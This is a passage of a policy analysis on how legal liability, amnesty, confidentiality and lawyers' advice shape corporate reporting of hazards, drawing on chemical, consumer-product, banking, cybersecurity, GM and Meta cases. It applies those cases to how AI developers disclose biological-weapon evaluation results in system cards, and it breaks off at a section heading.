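A pilot who qualifies for the FAA's penalty waiver avoids almost everything that made reporting risky, and the FAA can fix the hazard without punishing the pilot. An AI developer whose report could not be used against it would still face the commercial cost of a serious finding, and fixing the problem may be the most expensive consequence. Pilots also file partly because someone else may have seen the mistake, which is less likely with a private laboratory trial.

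The scientists who run these trials are more like pilots than their employers are. They could report to an independent body with no power to restrict models, much as pilots report to NASA. But the scientists would probably fear their employer more than the government, and a company with a six-person biology team could often guess who wrote a report.

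## Do companies disclose hazards in their own products when the law requires it?

The law puts the duty to report on the AI developer, although its scientists may resemble pilots. Chemical manufacturers, makers of consumer products and banks have worked under similar duties for decades. Chemical companies kept thousands of reportable studies in their files until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered small fixed fines to those that came forward and threatened the rest with large ones. Banks, by contrast, send the government millions of reports a year, and investigators seem to follow up only a small share of them.

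### The duty to report chemical risks

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must inform EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company has 30 days to report, and preliminary results or a draft can be enough to require a report (EPA's *Basic Information*). Congress was responding to cases such as vinyl chloride, whose manufacturers had been slow to disclose that it caused a rare liver cancer in workers (Auer, Kover and colleagues, *Toxic Substances*, 2016).

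The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company should report a statistically or biologically significant increase in tumors in an animal study even if its own review of all the evidence suggests the chemical is safe. It should also report serious toxic effects of a chemical still in research, even if it believes nobody is exposed. EPA spelled this out because it had caught companies explaining away such results.

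Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the developer first decides whether a risk is foreseeable and material. A rule modeled on the chemical one would require developers to report certain test results regardless of that judgment. The uplift trial described earlier fell just short of statistical significance. EPA's phrase "statistically or biologically significant" can be read to require reporting of an effect that is large enough to matter, even if the study was small. An AI rule could include a similar standard.

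Most of this reporting is public, but companies may claim some details as trade secrets. *Decades of Out of Control CBI* (2025) describes an older review that found such claims in more than a quarter of section 8(e) notices. About 80% of those claims covered the chemical's identity, and the public can do little with a result without knowing which chemical it concerns.

The duty covers only what a company already knows. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the act did not require routine testing. It cites a 1984 study that sampled EPA's chemical inventory and found no information on health effects for almost 80% of the chemicals. EPA could order tests only by writing a rule, which could take more than two years. By May 1994 it had issued rules covering 121 of about 72,000 chemicals. In 2016 Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests.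 Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that a duty to disclose will discourage testing, but these figures can't show how much the duty contributed to the lack of testing, since tests were expensive and companies had few legal reasons to run them anyway.

### The 1991 amnesty

By 1990 EPA suspected that many companies were withholding reportable studies. Some companies complained that the potential fines, up to $25,000 a day, discouraged them from searching their old files. In February 1991 the agency offered a one-time deal called the Compliance Audit Program. A company that joined would search its files and pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. It had to concede a violation for every study it submitted and give up its right to a hearing. If it left out a study that EPA later judged reportable, the ordinary fines applied.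 EPA also warned that it would pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

About 120 companies joined the amnesty and handed over more than 10,000 studies. 89 companies paid a total of about $22 million, or roughly $2,000 a study. EPA had received about 16,500 section 8(e) submissions by September 2006. If EPA counted each study separately, the amnesty brought in more submissions than all other reporting since 1977.

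Under these terms, confessing to withholding a study cost $6,000, while the maximum fine for withholding one for a year, at $25,000 a day, was about $9.1 million. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a company that expected to pay the maximum if caught would gain by confessing unless its chance of getting caught was below about 1 in 1,500. EPA had never persuaded a judge to impose the daily maximum, so companies probably expected to pay far less. But even for a company that expected to pay a thirtieth of the maximum, confessing was the better choice if its chance of getting caught was above 2%.

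Companies accepted these terms without protection from private lawsuits. The agreement settled only EPA's claims, and most of what the companies submitted became available to the public, including plaintiffs' lawyers. For many studies, fear of the regulator's fines must have been a bigger obstacle to disclosure than fear of lawsuits. But an animal study of one chemical among hundreds is usually weak evidence that the chemical harmed a particular person, whereas a finding that an AI model helps novices make a weapon could be central to a case.

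The total also overstates how much important information companies had been hiding. A cautious lawyer would advise paying $6,000 to settle a doubtful case rather than risking the ordinary fine. Once a company had submitted 167 animal studies, it had reached the $1 million cap and could submit more at no extra cost.

EPA later used similar terms with individual companies. Hewlett-Packard audited its facilities under a $600,000 limit on its liability, found enough violations to owe the full amount, and submitted nine section 8(e) reports, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. The manufacturer 3M disclosed 244 violations after a company-wide audit and paid about $1.5 million, or a little over $6,000 per violation (EPA, *3M Company Settlement*, 2006). Some of those violations were late reports of substantial risks. Minnesota's attorney general still sued 3M, and the attorney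 general's website includes EPA's announcement of the settlement as an exhibit.

### What DuPont left out

DuPont joined the 1991 program, but EPA later accused it of withholding important findings about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. According to EPA's memo on the case (EPA, 2005), DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies in 1981 and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it understood that drinking water in homes near its West Virginia plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. In 1997 EPA asked DuPont for all known toxicological information about PFOA as part of a waste permit, and DuPont's reply omitted the 1981 results.

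EPA learned of these findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for local residents, who had obtained the documents in a lawsuit against the company. DuPont argued that it had already reported similar results from animals and that the human data merely confirmed them. It also claimed that the 1991 program had excused it from reporting the contaminated water. EPA had revised the program's terms so many times that the judge said she had great difficulty making sense of them, and the agency feared it would recover nothing on that charge.

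The theoretical maximum fine for the 1981 data alone was $183.8 million. It would have fallen to $16.6 million if the judge had counted only the last five years, or to $6.1 million if she had decided that the omission did not directly disrupt EPA's work. In December 2005 DuPont settled all eight charges for $10.25 million and promised to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest administrative penalty in the agency's history, and it was about 0.04% of DuPont's annual sales. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle some 3,550 lawsuits over PFOA. DuPont could not have foreseen that figure in 1981, but the gap shows how small a regulator's fine can be compared with the liability that a frank report might bring.

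The case also complicates the argument for use protection. EPA got the documents because of the same discovery rules that make companies afraid to write things down. Bilott could still have obtained them if the law had protected only the report filed with the government. If it had also covered the underlying studies, he might not have been able to, and EPA might never have learned that DuPont's reports were incomplete.

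After EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, it noticed a significant increase in section 8(e) reports and in voluntary submissions from industry. Its memo gives no figures, and EPA had an interest in showing that the case had deterred others. In May 2006, DuPont told EPA that it had failed to submit some toxicity studies on rats (Reliable Plant). It sent 176 studies over the following year, 57 of them reportable, according to AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*, a copy of the agency's case data. In 2010, DuPont paid $3.3 million for the 57 reportable studies, or nearly $58,000 each.

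Section 8(e) reports have sometimes worked as Congress intended. Auer and colleagues, all former EPA officials, recall that section 8(e) notices of substantial risk made the agency concerned about a related chemical, PFOS, in the late 1990s. The American manufacturer then voluntarily stopped making it, and EPA strictly limited the use of about 270 similar chemicals.

But reports are useful only if someone reads them, and a company that knows its reports are piling up unread has less reason to worry about leaving something out. EPA counts 25,222 notices from 1977 to mid-December 2025 and says it reviews each one shortly after receipt. In October 2025, however, EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared an extensive backlog by reviewing more than 3,000 submissions, and that it had passed over 900 of them to other parts of the agency. The Intercept (2021) reported that EPA stopped regularly publishing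 the notices in 2019 for lack of money and staff, when it was receiving several hundred a year.

### Reporting a defect without admitting it

Companies that make, import or sell consumer products must report possible dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. They must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, and they normally have no more than 10 working days to investigate whether information is reportable.

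Two rules make these reports less risky for the company. Under the CPSC's *16 C.F.R. Part 1115*, a company can report a product while denying that it is defective, whereas the 1991 chemical program required companies to accept that each submission was a violation. The CPSC also makes no preliminary finding of a hazard if the company reports the problem and starts a recall within 20 working days. Both rules keep potentially damaging conclusions off the record, but neither prevents a plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

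Section 6(b) of the act generally bars the CPSC from releasing a section 15(b) report unless the commission has filed a complaint against the company, the company has agreed to a remedy or to publication, or the commission finds that public health and safety require disclosure. Before releasing other information that identifies a manufacturer, the CPSC usually has to give the company notice and a chance to comment.

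*Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), by the law firm Mintz, argues that Section 6(b) encourages reporting by reducing companies' fear that inaccurate or misleading disclosures will damage their reputations. *Delay and Secrecy* (2019), by the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that it delays warnings that consumers need. Both could be right, since whatever makes a company more comfortable reporting a hazard may also keep the people exposed to it from finding out.

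Companies have not always reported hazards promptly, even when their reports are confidential. The exercise company Peloton agreed in January 2023 to pay about $19 million, partly for reporting a treadmill hazard late. By the time it reported, it knew of more than 150 incidents in which the machine had pulled in people, pets or objects, including one that killed a child. The maximum fine for a related series of violations is $17.15 million, and executives can face prosecution. In November 2023 a jury convicted two executives at the American business of Gree, an appliance maker, of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. They were the first individuals convicted under the act for failing to report.

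A company has plenty of room to argue about whether a product has a "defect" that creates a "substantial" hazard. Section 37 of the act leaves little room for interpretation. A manufacturer must report when at least three lawsuits claiming that one model caused death or grievous injury have ended in a settlement or a victory for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The report is not an admission of a defect, and officials may use it only for the commission's own work (CPSC (2014)). But this trigger requires three people to have been badly hurt first. A precise trigger for biological risk would have to rest on test results instead.

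### The violations companies choose to disclose

Since 1995, EPA's Audit Policy has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations of environmental law, disclose them promptly and correct them. A company that meets all the conditions avoids the punitive part of the fine, though EPA may still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules. Unlike section 8(e), which covers newly discovered hazards, the policy mostly covers past violations. Researchers have studied it more closely than section 8(e) because they can compare the violations companies disclose with those EPA finds itself.

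Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations companies disclosed with those EPA found through its own enforcement, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Disclosed violations more often involved missing or incorrect paperwork, while those EPA found more often involved illegal emissions. Companies may have been hiding their worst violations. They may also have fixed serious problems before these became violations, or searched so thoroughly that they found trivial lapses an inspector would have missed. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. EPA had cited the number of disclosures as a sign of success, but that number is weak evidence about serious violations.

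Companies may disclose minor problems partly to earn goodwill. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* found that facilities were less likely to face an inspection soon after disclosing a violation. If a regulator treats any disclosure as a sign of honesty, a company can disclose a small problem to draw attention away from a larger one. An AI developer could do the same by reporting a modest biological finding in detail and a worse one vaguely.

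Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage disclosure. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the disclosure policy but whose violations were discovered in the same period. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led companies to disclose more. But regulators often discover violations by inspecting, so the comparison group had probably received more inspections than ordinary companies, which would make any effect of inspections harder to detect. The study also found that large companies were more likely than small ones to disclose, and that they mostly disclosed reporting violations.

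Short and Toffel (2008) compared facilities that disclosed with a broader range of regulated facilities and reached the opposite conclusion. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently experienced certain kinds of enforcement, such as an inspection, or if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for violations they reported. Neither study was an experiment, and regulators tend to inspect facilities where they expect problems, which would also have more to disclose. Still, Short and Toffel's comparison is better suited to the question, and their result fits Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting.

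The immunity came from laws that many American states have passed since Oregon adopted the first environmental audit statute in 1993. Some states give immunity from penalties for violations that a company reports, some give a privilege that keeps the company's internal audit out of court, and some give both. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that these laws had increased auditing or disclosure. The survey is weak evidence because it relied on companies' own accounts only a few years after most of the laws passed, but it offers little support for the idea that protecting internal audits will by itself make companies more open. A privilege may encourage a company to look for problems, but it also makes it safer to keep the results private, whereas immunity that depends on reporting rewards a company only if it discloses what it finds.

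### Too many reports from banks

Banks have almost every protection an AI developer might ask for when reporting hazards. When a bank suspects a customer is laundering money, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Federal law protects the bank from liability to the customer for filing. The bank may not reveal that the report exists and must refuse to produce it even if subpoenaed. Litigants can still get the ordinary transaction records behind it.

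Banks can face large penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, partly because it had failed to monitor and report such transactions. But a bank that reports an innocent customer pays little beyond the cost of the paperwork.

Takáts (2011) modeled a bank under such rules. The bank knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious, but it is never certain. As the fine for missing a case of money laundering rises, the bank reports weaker suspicions to protect itself. Investigators then can't tell which reports the bank took seriously, and they would learn nothing from the reports if it reported every transaction.

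Suppose 10 of a bank's 10,000 transactions involve money laundering, and investigators have time to examine 50 reports. A bank using its best judgment might report 50 transactions, including eight of the laundering cases, and investigators would find all eight. A bank afraid of being fined for missed cases might report 2,000, including all 10. Investigators picking 50 of those at random would have about a 22% chance of finding even one. To discourage this over-reporting, Takáts recommends lowering fines for missed cases and charging banks a small fee for each report.

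Banks filed about 80,000 suspicious activity reports in 1997. FinCEN received 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, though that count includes casinos, money-transfer companies and other businesses that the 1997 figure leaves out. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of the reports that large banks filed. The true share of useful reports could be much higher, because banks want to do less of this work and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. FinCEN seems to accept that banks have been too cautious, since in October 2025 it reminded them that they don't have to document every decision not to file.

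There are too few AI developers to overwhelm an office with millions of filings, but one of them could bury an important finding in a single long filing. A company worried about penalties for omission might send 1,000 pages of test results and mention on page 640 that novices had mastered a difficult step. Even the samples of test outputs that the EU's code requires could add to the clutter. Requiring the company to state its most serious finding on the first page, and to explain why it chose that one, would reduce the problem.

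### Which rules brought out serious findings?

Amnesty produced the largest burst of reports, but it was combined with a threat, and the two were better at getting companies to report old studies than their most damaging findings. DuPont accepted the amnesty but, according to EPA, still withheld the human data. The Audit Policy's penalty discounts mostly drew disclosures of minor violations. Both offers reduced what a company owed the regulator but did not protect it from claims by anyone else. That may be enough to persuade a company to report a routine toxicity study, but not one that could bring thousands of lawsuits.

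There is better evidence that a realistic chance of detection leads companies to make serious disclosures. DuPont produced its missing rat studies only after a plaintiff's lawyer had exposed its earlier omissions, and Short and Toffel found more disclosure after enforcement. But detection in the chemical cases depended on existing records, so the threat of it would have much less effect on an AI developer that had never run the relevant test.

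The evidence for precise triggers is weaker, because none of these programs changed the trigger while keeping everything else the same. EPA's list of reportable results removed some of companies' excuses for not reporting, and DuPont then used one that remained, arguing that its human data merely confirmed what it had already reported. Banks have to judge whether a transaction is "suspicious", and when in doubt they file a report. If the penalty for not reporting were low, a similarly vague trigger would allow a company to stay silent when in doubt.

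Secrecy was the factor least related to how well companies reported. Chemical companies submitted thousands of studies knowing that most of the contents would be public, while Peloton reported late to an agency that could rarely publish what it learned. Banks' reports are secret, and there are legal limits on how they can be used. Banks file many of them, but they are often unhelpful. Governments have other reasons to keep biological findings confidential, but these industries give little reason to expect that confidentiality alone will make companies report more candidly.

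## What happens to safety findings once lawyers expect a lawsuit?

Companies base their reports to regulators on internal records, and they often let lawyers influence what those records contain when they expect a lawsuit. The most direct evidence comes from companies recovering from cyberattacks, whose lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all. General Motors gave engineers a list of words to avoid, and former Meta researchers allege that lawyers restricted their work on harm to children.

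### Breach investigations without reports

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the specialists who work out how an attacker got in. The 23 lawyers advised companies from outside, and the study didn't include companies' own general counsel.

A company that discovers a breach often calls a lawyer first, sometimes because its insurer's emergency number connects to a law firm. The lawyer usually hires the investigators through a three-way contract with the company, to try to bring their findings under attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation.

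Many lawyers try to strengthen this claim by choosing investigators who have never worked for the company, even though newcomers need time to learn its network. They also restrict who hears the conclusions, so the employees who know the systems best may have to leave a call after answering a question. One investigator said evidence can disappear while lawyers pass requests back and forth.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list all the client's mistakes.

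Lawyers had two reasons for keeping recommendations out of the reports they did allow. First, an investigator might recommend nine improvements and the company might make only three. If a later attack exploits one of the six remaining weaknesses, a plaintiff can say the company ignored its own expert. Second, general security advice makes the investigation look like an ordinary business service, which weakens the claim that it served a legal purpose.

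Lawyers edited the rest of the text too. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a server vulnerable.

The companies with the worst security were often the least likely to get a report. Several lawyers were more willing to request one if the client had been well protected. Suppose 100 companies are breached, and half of them had good security. If lawyers request reports on 20 of the well-protected companies and 2 of the poorly protected ones, an official who reads all 22 will conclude that breaches mostly happen to careful companies.

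Many lawyers thought clients could get the advice they needed by phone. Most investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can usefully read out 7,000 network addresses, and that the person on the call may soon leave the company. Without a written report, technical staff also lose a document they could use to ask management for money. Investigators have a commercial interest, since recommendations can help them sell further services, but several lawyers also considered spoken advice inadequate.

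The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, because the lawyers were describing their own instructions and openly gave fear of litigation as the reason. But interviews can't show how common the practices are across the industry or prove what causes them.

### The Capital One ruling

Many of the lawyers blamed a court decision about Capital One, an American bank. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million of its customers and credit card applicants. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant wrote a report on how the attack unfolded, which defenses failed and what the bank should fix. Customers suing the bank asked for the report.

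A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's forensic report on the bank's data breach on May 26, 2020. The judge accepted that litigation was likely when Mandiant investigated, but concluded that the report would have taken the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach.

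The bank had also given the report to its board, its accountants and four regulators. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that sharing the report didn't necessarily waive work-product protection, but the judge treated it as a sign that the report mainly served business and regulatory purposes. A district judge upheld the order on June 25. Work-product protection was the only issue at that stage, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*.

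An AI developer would struggle to claim this protection for a report that the law requires, since it would have to write the report whether or not it expected a lawsuit. Under the reasoning in *Capital One*, sharing an internal investigation with officials could also make it harder to withhold that investigation from plaintiffs.

After the ruling, some lawyers changed their practice sharply. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of investigations used to end in a written report, but at least 75% now did not. Another had received no reports since the decision. The ruling probably sped up an existing trend, because lawyers running other kinds of internal investigation already tended to prefer spoken reports.

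Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that lawyers exaggerate the legal risk. Most data breaches don't lead to lawsuits, and few of the lawsuits that are filed reach discovery. A focus on privilege also keeps lawyers in charge of investigations they might not otherwise lead. If lawyers do exaggerate the risk, a law that reduced it might change their advice less than its sponsors hoped.

### Security tests before a breach

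Most biological capability tests are more like routine security tests than investigations after a breach. Courts rarely treat routine security tests as privileged, and the safety reviews in *Dowling* were not privileged either.

Even so, Schwarcz and colleagues found little evidence that fear of lawsuits significantly reduces this testing. Most of the people they asked thought a company gains far more by finding its weaknesses than it risks in court. One lawyer thought a test was unlikely to identify the same flaw that a later attacker used. But some lawyers worried that clients would test less, and several tried to keep alarming language out of the results. One who received a report full of red warnings told the investigators to leave it as a draft.

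This is evidence against the prediction that legal exposure will stop developers from testing. Early knowledge seems to have been worth more to these companies than the exposure it created. The balance could differ for biological weapons. A company's network may have hundreds of flaws, but an AI developer tests for a few specific dangers, so its finding is more likely to match what an attacker later did. A single attack could also lead to far larger claims than most data breaches. It is easier to imagine an AI developer softening its wording, because that lets the company learn from the test without keeping such a damaging record.

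### Words that General Motors engineers should avoid

General Motors (GM) trained its engineers to soften their wording. In May 2014 the company admitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that it had reported a defective ignition switch late. The switch could slip out of the "run" position during driving, which cut the engine's power and could stop the airbags from inflating. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

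NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement with GM, imposed the maximum penalty of $35 million for late reporting. The agency attached slides from a January 2008 GM training session. They list almost 70 "judgment words" to avoid in reports and presentations. Some, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", would be odd in any engineering document, but the list also includes "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "problem". The suggested replacements are "issue", "condition" or "matter" for "problem", and "does not perform to design" for "defective".

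Some of this was good advice. An engineer learns more from "visible crack 25mm long" than from "bad", and the slides also told staff to make sure someone dealt with each risk they identified. But the list discouraged both "defect" and "safety related", and a carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect is related to safety. An engineer who followed the list would find it hard to state plainly that a car had such a defect, which is the report that should lead to that notification.

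GM had also reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from people driving company cars, and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language. It cited as unhelpful one driver's comment that the wheels were too soft and weak and could cause a serious problem. Although this was an opinion, it identified a part for engineers to check.

GM's slides used memos from other carmakers as warnings. In a 1999 memo, a DaimlerChrysler manager assessed a survey that NHTSA wanted on vehicles that slipped from park into reverse. The manager listed a "significant risk" that the survey could support a product liability theory the company had long ignored. Lawyers in a suit against the company later used the memo at trial. The memo is a rare written example of a company counting legal exposure as a reason not to investigate a hazard, and GM presented it to engineers as a lesson in careful writing.

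David Friedman, then NHTSA's acting head, said at the press conference announcing the settlement that the training discouraged words engineers need when they warn their superiors, and that it could have made GM's other failings worse (Friedman 2014, *GM Consent Order Press Conference*). NHTSA did not establish that the training delayed the recall. The problem began years before the 2008 session, and some later warnings were clear. In September 2012 an engineer wrote in an email that a driver's knee could turn the ignition off and that the airbags would then not deploy. Senior executives received detailed briefings around the same time, but GM didn't report the defect until February 2014.

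Under the settlement, GM had to disavow this kind of advice in its training. Most of its other obligations ended after three years, but this one has no end date.

GM also hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to lead an internal inquiry, which interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Some employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The inquiry found no evidence of any such order. Employees had passed the supposed rule on to one another for years. Fear of lawsuits can therefore lead people to write less down even when no lawyer has told them to, and a new legal protection might do little until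 employees heard of it and believed it.

The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accused Valukas of building what was in effect a corporate defense against criminal charges. The center, a consumer group, said his report left out evidence that top managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's account of who knew what, but the evidence about missing notes is more credible because it embarrassed GM, which paid for the inquiry.

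### The dispute over Meta's research

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children using its virtual reality products. They were among a group of current and former employees who had given documents to Congress. The group alleged that Meta's lawyers screened research on sensitive subjects, sometimes blocked it, and encouraged researchers to describe findings vaguely or to involve a lawyer so that the company could claim privilege.

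Sattizahn described a 2023 research interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of that claim.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said that its critics had selected examples to support a false story, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual reality division. It also said that privacy rules require it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The approvals show that research continued, but not whether lawyers changed the results. The Senate hearing on these allegations did not settle them.

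A court examined similar claims in a separate case, the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to young users. Meta had claimed privilege over some messages between its lawyers and researchers. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ruled that the privilege did not apply, because of the exception for legal advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. She found evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove parts of their findings on harm to teenagers to limit Meta's liability. Meta disagreed with the ruling, describing the messages as routine legal advice and saying that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings.

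The ruling is stronger evidence than the Senate testimony because a judge considered arguments from both sides. But a judge can apply this exception on less proof than a plaintiff needs to win a fraud case, so the ruling does not establish that Meta committed fraud.

In March 2026 two juries found against Meta, and its internal documents were part of the evidence in both trials. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the social media addiction case mentioned earlier. Meta disputed both verdicts. Neither jury had to decide whether lawyers had suppressed research. Other companies could still take the trials as another reason to avoid written records, as McGregor argues, or as a warning not to ignore their own research.

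### Would secrecy or less liability bring the records back?

Even a regulator that keeps secrets well can't obtain a report that nobody wrote. One regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that companies usually had no report to give, and that asking for one had become a half-hearted routine. Federal laws on cyber incidents protect some information that companies share with the government, but Schwarcz and colleagues point out that these laws do little to make companies investigate thoroughly and write down the results.

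The regulator's power seemed to matter more than a promise of secrecy. A state insurance regulator could usually get information about breaches at insurers because it could threaten their licenses. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, because clients had to deal with it on other matters, but didn't think it worth cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission. These accounts come from a handful of people, and none compares how the same company behaved with and without a promise of secrecy.

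Making the internal records privileged would address the lawyers' stated fear more directly. Schwarcz and colleagues recommend this for investigations after a breach, but not for earlier security tests, because plaintiffs and regulators need those to hold careless companies accountable. They would also require breached companies to disclose standardized evidence about what happened. Nobody has tested the privilege and the disclosure rule together, and their interviews can't show whether companies with this protection would become more secure.

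Lawsuits also uncover hazards that companies miss. GM spent years failing to explain why airbags in its Chevrolet Cobalt did not inflate. The explanation came from a lawsuit by the family of a young woman who died in a Cobalt. The family's investigator took apart two ignition switches, compared them and found that GM had changed the part. If GM had faced less liability, its engineers might have written more freely, but the family would have had less reason to pay for the investigation that found the fault.

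Insurers could also push for better records. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI systems that act with little supervision, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from cyber insurance and seem to expect similar trouble with AI. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also want governments to clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier.

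Schwarcz and colleagues found that cyber insurers almost never received such findings in writing, partly because lawyers feared that sharing them would waive privilege. Insurers mostly accepted this, since they would often have to pay if the findings helped a plaintiff win. One foreign insurer did get a report by refusing to pay the claim without it.

A report that an insurer demands after a biological attack would come too late to prevent it. Trout and colleagues expect risks on this scale to need special arrangements, possibly including a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers. Such an insurer could ask to see test results before covering a model, but developers would then have to trust it with the same documents they fear handing to a court.

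## How frank have AI developers been so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of what their models can do with biology, even though no law stops a plaintiff from quoting those accounts. Lawyers for a breached company, by contrast, often prefer that nobody write a report. Both AI companies treat their current models as able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have published less. Almost nothing is known about what any of these five companies tells governments in confidence.

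### Anthropic's findings

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, uses two danger levels. A CB-1 model can significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A CB-2 model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with extra biological safeguards.

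"Treats" is a careful word. The card for an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, explains that Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, so it conservatively assumes that it has. This lets the company act on a danger without conceding that the danger is real, much as a manufacturer can report a product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission while denying that it is defective. A plaintiff could still quote the statement to show that Anthropic foresaw the risk.

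The Mythos 5.1 card gives many of the underlying results. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, where human experts averaged 0.22. It did badly on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, meeting all the criteria for only one of 10 pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real-world success and plans to drop it.

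Expert opinions were mixed. The biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic published the disagreement, which also shows how much a conclusion can depend on a few people.

The most awkward result came from a defensive exercise in which five teams, each with AI experts to help them use the model, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests the model can replace some scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 is meant to detect. Anthropic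 still concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards for vetted organizations. The commentator Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. But no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

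A company can publish many numbers and still have full control over the conclusion drawn from them. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have put it above. Mowshowitz also doubted that these methods would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic also changed its definition of CB-2 in 2026. The old definition covered models that could significantly help attackers make novel weapons, while the new one covers only models that can substitute for scarce specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, and objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in its policy. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet placed it below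 CB-2, which it might not have been able to do under the old definition.

### Disclosing failures and misuse

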